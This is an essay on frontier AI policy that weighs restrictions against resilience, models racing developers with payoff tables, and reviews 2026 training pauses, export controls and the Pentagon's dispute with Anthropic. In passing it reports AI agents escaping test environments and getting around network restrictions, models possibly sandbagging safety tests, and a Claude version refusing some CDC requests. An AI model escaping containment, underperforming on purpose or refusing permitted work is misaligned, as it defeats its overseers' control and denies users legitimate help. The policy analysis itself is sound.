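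CAISI's experience supports the critics. Transformer reports that neither AI companies nor the rest of the federal government legally has to listen to the agency, and that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but its influence also comes from its close links to the rest of the government. Congress can't create such links for CAISI just by spending more, and without influence, an agency with $84 million would produce reports that nobody uses.

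The objection is a better reason to pair cheap measures with some authority, such as a legal duty on developers to give CAISI access, than to skip them. A government that wanted to restrict research would need people who could tell when to start and whether companies were complying, and most of the Institute for Progress's list is meant to create that ability. The main danger is that politicians treat the list as a complete answer. Congress has not gone even as far as the list. A bill before the House in the summer would have raised CAISI's budget to only $20 million, the most the chamber's spending limits allowed.

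### Should resilience come before restriction?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to justify restrictions. They think governments should first make society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They also doubt that safety can be built into a model. Rinehart quotes their view that even models made safe "can easily be used for malicious purposes".

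The break-even rule gives this argument a good deal of support. The case for the $200 billion restriction depends on guesses about L, which could reasonably differ by a factor of ten. Spending on resilience depends much less on those guesses because many of its benefits arrive even if the risk proves small. Secure computers protect a hospital against ordinary criminals, released models and models that escape from a laboratory, whichever country they come from. Resilience can also make restrictions unnecessary. The Institute for Progress argues that if defenders had been able to patch new flaws quickly, Claude Mythos need not have led the government to restrict access.

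Uncertainty doesn't show that the risk is small. A government that declines to restrict research is also acting on an estimate that the probability is below the break-even level. If that level is 13%, not knowing the probability is no reason to assume it is 5% rather than 20%. People who put resilience first still need to say what evidence would persuade them to accept a restriction.

Resilience also works better against cyber risks than biological ones. Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, and AI can help write it. Biological defences depend on factories, stockpiles and ventilation systems, which take years to build. The Institute for Progress judges that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than the defences against them, and that advances in AI help the attacks more. Putting resilience first is therefore sound policy for most cyber risks,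 but for biological risks a government may need to restrict the most dangerous capabilities while it builds defences.

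## Does the measure punish cautious developers and countries?

A developer that slows down to make its models safer loses ground to competitors that don't. A good measure reduces this disadvantage by holding competitors to a similar standard, rather than adding to it with burdens that fall only on the careful developer. Cautious countries can face the same problem.

### A race between two developers

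Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to go slow or fast. Only A has published safety commitments. If both go slow, each gets a payoff of 3. If both go fast, they still divide the market but run a higher risk, so each gets 1. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table gives A's payoff first.

| Choices | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for either going fast | Penalty of 2 for A only |
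|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A slow, B fast | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A fast, B slow | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both fast | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Without a penalty, each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and get 1, although each would get 3 if both went slow. A penalty of 2 for going fast makes going slow the better choice for both, because a developer then gets 3 instead of 2 if the other goes slow, and 0 instead of −1 if the other goes fast. Any penalty above 1 would work, but only if developers expect to receive it. If the regulator notices only 40% of violations, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per violation, which is too low to stop either developer from going fast.

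Now suppose the penalty applies only to developers with published safety commitments, and only A has them. B still goes fast. A's best reply is to go slow and get 0, since going fast would give it −1. The law has lowered the careful developer's payoff from 1 to 0 and raised its rival's from 1 to 4. A could restore its payoff to 1 by withdrawing its commitments, so the law also discourages developers from making any.

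California's SB 53 has a mild version of this flaw. It fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, but it sets no minimum standard for how well those frameworks must control risk. A developer can therefore reduce its chance of being fined by promising less. The fines are too small to matter much to these companies, but larger fines would make the problem worse.

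Developers might restrain themselves without a law if they race repeatedly and can see what the others do. Suppose each goes slow until another goes fast, and then goes fast permanently. A developer that goes fast first gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so going slow is in its interest if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all companies could let them de-escalate step by step in this way. But the threat of later losses won't deter a developer that expects its next model to give it an unbeatable lead.

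Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives a more detailed model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. It is 1 if a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it is as good as winning. If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can afford a safety level of

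s = Δ / e,

up to the maximum of 1. At any higher level, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

A legal minimum level of safety helps because the follower can't go below it. With an enmity of 1, a minimum of 0.5 for both teams would let the leader choose 0.8 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 20%. Applying the minimum only to the leader would have the opposite of the intended effect, because the follower could overtake with no safety at all.

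The model also suggests that disclosure laws could increase the danger by telling teams more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting a little safety would let it win. But the model covers only one race, so it leaves out the benefit of seeing that a rival is keeping its word. A law could preserve that benefit and limit the danger by requiring developers to publish their safety measures and incidents but send detailed capability results only to the regulator.

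### How rules penalise careful developers

Disclosure can harm the reputation of the developers that look hardest for problems. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had escaped the test environment, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. The Institute for Progress says that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

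The remedy is to require every frontier developer to search for such incidents as well as report them. But a regulator can more easily check that a search took place than that it was thorough. Lighter penalties for self-reported incidents would encourage honesty, though they could also excuse negligence.

Rules triggered by a developer's own tests have a similar problem. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own framework, which required stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A rival with easier tests could have launched an identical model, so a law that relied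 on each developer's own results would reward easier tests.

An outside body could instead give every developer the same tests. This would need more expert testers than governments now employ, and a developer might train its model to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research. Both methods require deep access to the company.

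Exemptions for existing models can penalise a developer for waiting. The EU's AI Act gave developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the market before 2 August 2025. A developer that released a model in July 2025 therefore had two years to comply, while one that spent another month testing had to do so at once. Similarly, a law that covered only training runs begun after 2026 would apply to the run that Anthropic postponed from November to January, but not to a rival's run that began on time.

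Applying the rules from the same date to every model still in use would remove this advantage. But developers might lack the records or tests they need for older models, and might withdraw useful models rather than pay to comply.

Limits based on past behaviour can do the same harm. Suppose two companies have equal computing power, and the careful one uses 40% of it for research while the other uses 60%. If a law requires both to halve their share, they end up at 20% and 30%, so the careful company still has less computing power for research. A common limit of 40% would require only the less careful company to cut back.

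### Antitrust law and joint restraint

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. A court could see the agreement as a cartel, and customers who sued successfully could claim three times their losses. Companies might win by showing that the agreement was reasonable, but few would want to risk a lawsuit.

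A company can delay a model on its own without this risk. The law therefore deters joint restraint, which has a payoff of 3 in the game, but not lone restraint, which has a payoff of 0. The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the New York lawmakers proposed in September would have to deal with this problem.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they do research together. It is poorly suited to a slowdown because it largely excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the joint project. Congress could create a new safe harbour, which would protect companies from antitrust claims if they meet certain conditions. It should cover only specific safety steps, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, require companies to publish their agreements, and expire unless Congress renews it.

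Even a narrow antitrust safe harbour would let large companies agree to compete less. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, accuses Amodei of wanting an antitrust waiver together with restrictions on open-weight models, so that the leading companies in effect regulate themselves. Joint testing standards or shared reports of security incidents would need much less protection than a joint limit on research. A government that wants a slowdown can avoid most of the antitrust problem by requiring one, because companies can then comply without making an agreement with each other.

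### The voluntary delays of 2026

OpenAI's delays followed its own accidents. It stopped training in July after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the intrusion and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that extra monitoring had added 20% to computing costs.

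These steps did little visible harm to OpenAI's position. About two weeks after the August announcement, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's best model (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

The second pause probably cost more. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI would not restart the affected run, so the company lost at least some of the computing it had already paid for. ChatGPT stayed online, which protected most of the company's revenue. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026),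 so the pause lasted at most four weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay was different because no accident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff off work on advancing the frontier. Anthropic also announced its experimental 14-day wait before using new models in research.

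Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. But research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. This suggests that Anthropic also loses only days of progress. By the same reasoning, the 14-day wait would be a larger sacrifice if Anthropic kept it up for years. Neither step took any current product off the market.

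Anthropic could also afford to wait. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November after an $81 billion stock offering, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A smaller developer that needed a new model to attract its next investors would find the same delay much harder.

In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked on 1 December whether any other company would also delay a model. No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the following days, but it is too soon to judge. OpenAI's earlier pauses are weak evidence that one company's restraint leads others to follow, because OpenAI was responding to its own incidents.

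An older case suggests that rivals copy caution more readily when it costs them little. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. He thought this had "real commercial consequences", and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT started the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start. When Anthropic later published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, other companies adopted similar policies within months, which cost them much less than giving up six months of sales.

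In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way good practices spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that it works best for the leading company, whose success also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety standard is far too low.

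Anthropic has been sceptical of a pause by one company. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, relays its statement that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. Voluntary delays are a useful way to test how to slow down, but governments shouldn't expect competitors to copy the expensive ones.

### Should a leading company define caution?

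*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting a company that is winning the race decide what counts as careful. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rules would cost it little and its rivals more. Karpf also points out that Amodei's concern about AI wasn't strong enough to delay the stock offering.

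This objection is difficult for the fairness test because a rule that rewards past caution can look the same as one that protects a leading company. Under both, the company that already follows the rule has to change the least. Asking whether the rule requires a result or a particular company's method helps to tell them apart. Requiring every developer to copy Anthropic's evaluation programme would favour Anthropic, but developers could choose their own monitoring if the rule only required them to detect and report escaped models within three days.

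Another check is whether the proposal would burden its author. A compulsory waiting period for using new models in research would slow Anthropic too. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and says complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

Karpf is still right that a voluntary standard lasts only as long as the company wants it to. He notes that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. A public body should therefore decide what caution requires, after hearing from several developers and from people outside those companies.

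### How far behind is China?

A country that limits its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't. It can require foreign companies to meet the same safety standards if they want to sell there, but it can't cap research at laboratories abroad. The Institute for Progress therefore warns that domestic-only limits might put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

How much the United States can restrain its developers without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. The Institute for Progress puts China's lag at about 8 months, and the AI Futures Project at 4 to 8 months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a gap of only about 3 months in December. A measure that delayed American developers by 6 months would leave them ahead if the lag is 8 months and behind if it is 3, assuming that Chinese developers kept their pace.

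The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Raschka used benchmark scores to compare the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, with the best closed models available to the public. This leaves out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. If that delay were typical of American companies, and Chinese companies released their models at once, a public lag of 3 months would mean a real lag of about 4.5 months. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so the correction could be smaller.

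The two longer estimates date from the summer, and the gap may have narrowed since then. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is if it has trained on a stronger model's answers and learned to do well on familiar kinds of tasks.

The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. That is longer than the current lag because Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is the better figure for judging a complete halt. Raschka's figure is more useful for judging misuse by criminals, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

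A government that doesn't trust any of these figures could slow its developers, track the gap, and let them speed up again if China came too close. This is the AI Futures Project's fallback if China doesn't slow down too. The risk is that the gap closes unnoticed, or that developers need months to get back to full speed.

Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay in the lead. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. American politics also makes Lifland's plan unlikely for now. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting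 on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Any agreement would also need a way to verify that both sides were keeping to it.

### Export controls

The main argument for linking export controls to AI safety is that a country that lengthens its lead can exercise more restraint without falling behind. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

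Some people took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training models cheaply, as evidence that the controls had failed. In his talk at CFR, Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. More chips still produced a better model at any given time, so in his view cheaper training made it more important to limit China's supply.

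His figure also gives a rough estimate of how much time the controls can gain. If China has half as much computing power as the United States, and both benefit equally from falling costs, it reaches each level of capability six months later, because costs halve in that time. With a tenth as much, it would be about 20 months behind. The actual lags of 3 to 8 months would correspond to the United States having only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much computing power as China. Either China's shortage of computing power is smaller than many people think, or smuggled chips, copied methods and training on American models make up for part of it. On these assumptions, halving China's computing power relative to the United States would add another six months to the lag.

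The gain is temporary, because the cost of developing AI with a given level of dangerous capability keeps falling. Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could eventually make the controls useless. They can also penalise the country that imposes them. If only American companies stop selling chipmaking machines to China, their foreign competitors may take the orders, so the Institute for Progress wants allies to adopt the same limits.

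Controls might also make the race more hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.6 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.5. If controls raised the lead to 0.4 but also raised enmity to 0.8, the safety level would still be 0.5. Supporters instead expect a longer lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations, but nobody has measured either effect.

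American developers could use the extra months to go faster instead of doing safety work, and export controls don't prevent this. The controls support caution only if another rule or a firm commitment ensures that developers use the time for safety work.

### Action against distillation

Distillation reduces the cost of catching up, so the Institute for Progress wants several US agencies and Congress to help companies prevent it. Companies could close accounts that collect answers in bulk, show customers less of a model's reasoning, and warn one another about suspicious customers.

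Unlike export controls, these steps don't stop ordinary customers in other countries from buying chips. But a company that generates millions of answers for its own product can look much like one that is copying the model, so strict limits would inconvenience legitimate customers. Determined copiers could also spread their requests over many accounts. Limits on access do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

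Critics also suspect a commercial motive, because preventing distillation protects the leading American companies from cheaper competitors. A government could reduce this concern by acting only against large-scale copying of the most capable models and leaving academic research alone.

Action against distillation would also change the effect of an American slowdown. Chinese developers that could no longer learn from American models would start further behind, but a slowdown would slow them less because they would depend less on American progress. The American lead would be longer at first but would shrink more with each month of the slowdown.

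Better security is easier to combine with restraint. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would. If Anthropic uses its six-week delay to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could protect more of its lead than it takes away.

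## Could the authority be misused?

Any measure stronger than advice gives officials power over AI companies, and officials may use that power for something other than safety. They might punish a company that criticises the government, go easy on an ally, or stretch the power to cover matters the legislature never authorised them to regulate. Companies can also gain so much influence over officials that the rules serve the industry more than the public, which economists call regulatory capture. Guarding against one of these problems can make the other worse. For example, strong rights of appeal protect a company from a vindictive official, but they also let a rich company delay an honest official's decisions in court for years.

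### Imagining a hostile administrator

A practical check is to imagine that a hostile or corrupt administrator holds the power, list what that person could lawfully do with it, and ask who could stop each act and how soon. For example, if a law lets an agency block any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" but doesn't define the phrase, such an administrator might be able to block a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

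| What the administrator could do | Who could stop it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Block a critic's model | A court | Weeks for a temporary order, months for a ruling |
| Keep asking a critic for more tests | Perhaps nobody, because there is no decision to appeal | Never, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Approve an ally's model after a weak review | Rivals or the public, if the law lets them sue | Probably after the release |
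| Count a chatbot's political opinions as a "risk" | A court, if it reads the phrase narrowly | Months |
| Threaten any of these in private | Nobody, unless the company speaks out | Unknown |

The last column matters because a company can lose a lot of money while it waits to win in court. Suppose a blocked model costs its developer $100 million a week. If the courts take 26 weeks, the developer loses $2.6 billion even if it is certain to win, so it would do better to accept any demand that costs less than that. If the courts took two weeks, it would gain only by accepting demands that cost less than $200 million. Slow courts therefore make threats more effective, and if the developer gives in to a threat, there is no decision for a judge to review.

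### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented case of officials using a broad power against a frontier developer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

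On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation, which the government had never before applied to a domestic company, followed on 3 March. In an earlier order in the same case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave examples of how broad these measures were. The National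 Endowment for the Arts couldn't have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude-based customer service chatbot couldn't have been a defence contractor.

Federal agencies quickly obeyed. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management announced the same day that they were cutting off Anthropic's models, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week.

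Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from a 2010 act and protects sensitive military computer systems from sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The judges named the second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It comes from a 2018 act and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the 2018 act could be used to exclude a company from all federal contracts, while § 3252 covers only defence contracts. Lawfare reported only one known earlier public use of these powers.

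### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations on 9 March in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| Government action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | California court blocked it |
| Ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | California court blocked it |
| Designation under § 3252 | California court struck it down on 27 August |
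| Designation under § 4713 | Washington appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded § 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions, in which officials warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August, however, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Yet the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had told Anthropic in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close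 here".

The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. It rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

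The Pentagon's worry about reliability had some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

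That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. The ban on contractors is therefore the clearest misuse. The government retreated from it in court, where its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for other work, the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Whether the designations were misuse is harder to judge, because it depends on how much of the Pentagon's stated fear was genuine.

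On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided its case, so the wider bans remained blocked, but the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own purchases under the 2018 act.

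### What the dispute means for safety regulation

The dispute shows how far officials may stretch a word like "risk" when they quarrel with a company. Officials also punished Anthropic for being more cautious than they wanted. The same officials could use a power created for AI safety to punish a developer for its safety restrictions. However, Hegseth used powers over government purchasing, so the dispute doesn't show that a safety regulator would behave the same way.

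Companies are not necessarily safer from misuse of government power if Congress passes no safety law. The government already had the powers it used in February and March, and it forced Anthropic to shut off two models in June without any federal law on frontier safety. A precise new law could reduce the danger if it also limited these older powers. Otherwise, it would give a hostile administrator one more power to use.

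The dispute also shows how long court review can take. The California court issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. The court in Washington took 28 days to deny Anthropic's emergency request and 200 days from filing to rule against it. The protection a company gets may therefore depend on which law the administrator chooses. The June shutdown lasted about as long as the California court took to act, so an order of that length could do its damage before any judge ruled.

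### Are numerical limits harder to abuse?

The AI Futures Project argues that limits on measurable quantities are harder to abuse than judgments of risk. If every frontier developer has to obey the same limit on computing power for research, officials can't use the limit to single out a company they dislike. A company could still bribe them to ignore a breach, but computing records would help others prove the breach. If a company's fate depended on an assessor's estimate of risk, bias in the estimate would be hard to prove. The Pentagon's final argument against Anthropic was similarly hard to check, because no record can show whether a company deserves trust.

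The argument is sound as far as the limit itself goes, but officials also grant exemptions, choose whom to inspect and set the number.

Exemptions can undo a limit for favoured companies. Under one of the project's proposals, developers would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% to make models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, which discourages them from using it to improve their products. But the rules would allow some exceptions approved in advance, and auditors could allow more secrecy in particular cases. Suppose a friendly auditor lets one company count ordinary product research as safety research, and this takes up 10 of the 25 percentage points. That company would then use 15% of its computing power to make models more capable, three times the share its rivals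 are allowed.

Officials can also enforce the same rule more strictly against some companies than others. If the fine for a breach is $1 billion, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a critic but a 10% chance of catching an ally, the expected fine is $900 million for the critic and $100 million for the ally. The solution is to inspect every company, which is practical when only a handful are at the frontier. Under the project's plan, auditors would have continuing access to every company, so officials would no longer choose which ones to inspect, although some auditors could still be more thorough than others.

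The choice of number can favour a company even when the same number applies to all. To meet a 70% minimum, a developer that already uses 65% of its computing power to serve customers would have to raise that share by 5 percentage points, while one that uses 30% would have to raise it by 40. An official could deliberately hurt the second company with a rule that never mentions it. The project also proposes that the government adjust the minimums as it learns how fast AI is advancing, which would give officials more chances to do this. Congress could require them to publish a formula in advance and apply changes to everyone on the same date, but they would then respond more slowly to surprises.

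Even so, a numerical limit is an improvement, because outsiders can see and compare these three kinds of decision more easily than a private judgment about risk. The drawback is that a simple limit applies equally to careful and reckless research. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run system based on risk ideal, but accepts that a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with it than with a numerical limit. The case for a numerical limit is therefore stronger when people have less trust in the government that will run the system.

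### Capture by the companies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit, because a few companies with a lot to gain can organise more easily than millions of people with a little to lose. If a rule moves $300 million a year from 300 million consumers to three companies, each consumer loses $1 and each company gains $100 million, so only the companies have a good reason to hire lobbyists. One of Stigler's examples was the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

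Stigler's theory suggests that leading AI companies would want rules that keep out newcomers. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) were instead mainly concerned that industry influence would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems get attention. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are the opinions of a small group, so they show how capture might happen but don't measure how often it has.

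Developers' control of information may be the most serious of these problems in frontier AI. Regulators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to conclude that their models are safe, and says it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure.

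Political spending by AI companies and their backers has risen quickly. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Much larger sums now go to elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards. Amodei has since promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own proposals on model testing and job losses.

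These sums show how much the companies want to influence policy, not whether they have succeeded. Spending on opposite sides of a rule may partly cancel out, so a rule that every leading company supports deserves closer scrutiny than one they disagree about. An evaluator can also ask who drafts the technical standards, who pays the assessors, and whether officials expect to work for the companies later. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stricter ethics rules. These steps would help the regulator question what companies tell it, but hiring experts would take time.

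### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Lawmakers can make both kinds of misuse harder, usually by accepting some delay.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow statutory purpose | Widening the remit | A new danger may need a new law, which can take years |
| Published reasons | Acting on a grudge or a favour | Days or weeks to write them |
| Fast judicial review | Using delay as a punishment | None if the order stays in force meanwhile; otherwise weeks |
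| Independent assessors | Biased judgments by officials | Weeks or months |
| Expiry date | Keeping a power or an order after its reason has gone | None at first, but officials must spend time on renewals |

Anthropic's June 2026 framework is a useful test case because it combines a strong power with several of these limits. As Anthropic describes it, the government could block the deployment of dangerous models, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. The power would cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Amodei also wants decisions to take account of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrariness.

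A hostile administrator would find it hard to use this power against a developer for its chatbot's political opinions or for refusing to sign a military contract. Automated research is a weaker limit, because any strong coding model can help with AI research, so the administrator could cite it against almost every frontier model. A better rule would require evidence that the model's research ability substantially increases one of the other three risks. The law could also state that a developer's public criticism, or its honest restrictions on customers, can never justify an order. This should be explicit because, as the two supply-chain rulings show, judges may disagree about whether a purpose is narrow.

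Both developers and officials could misuse the power to choose an assessor. Developers could look for a lenient one, and officials could send a harsh one to a developer that has criticised them. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private assessors that the government authorises and inspects, but officials could still put pressure on private assessors by threatening to withdraw their authorisation. Assigning assessors at random from an approved list would reduce both problems. It wouldn't make assessments faster, though, and METR's detailed study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is far too long to wait when a model may be about to cause harm.

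Published reasons helped in California, where Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with the facts. But the government wrote most of its justification after acting, and gave Anthropic the full documents only after the company sued. A law should make an order invalid unless it comes with reasons. Officials could show secret evidence to a judge instead of publishing it.

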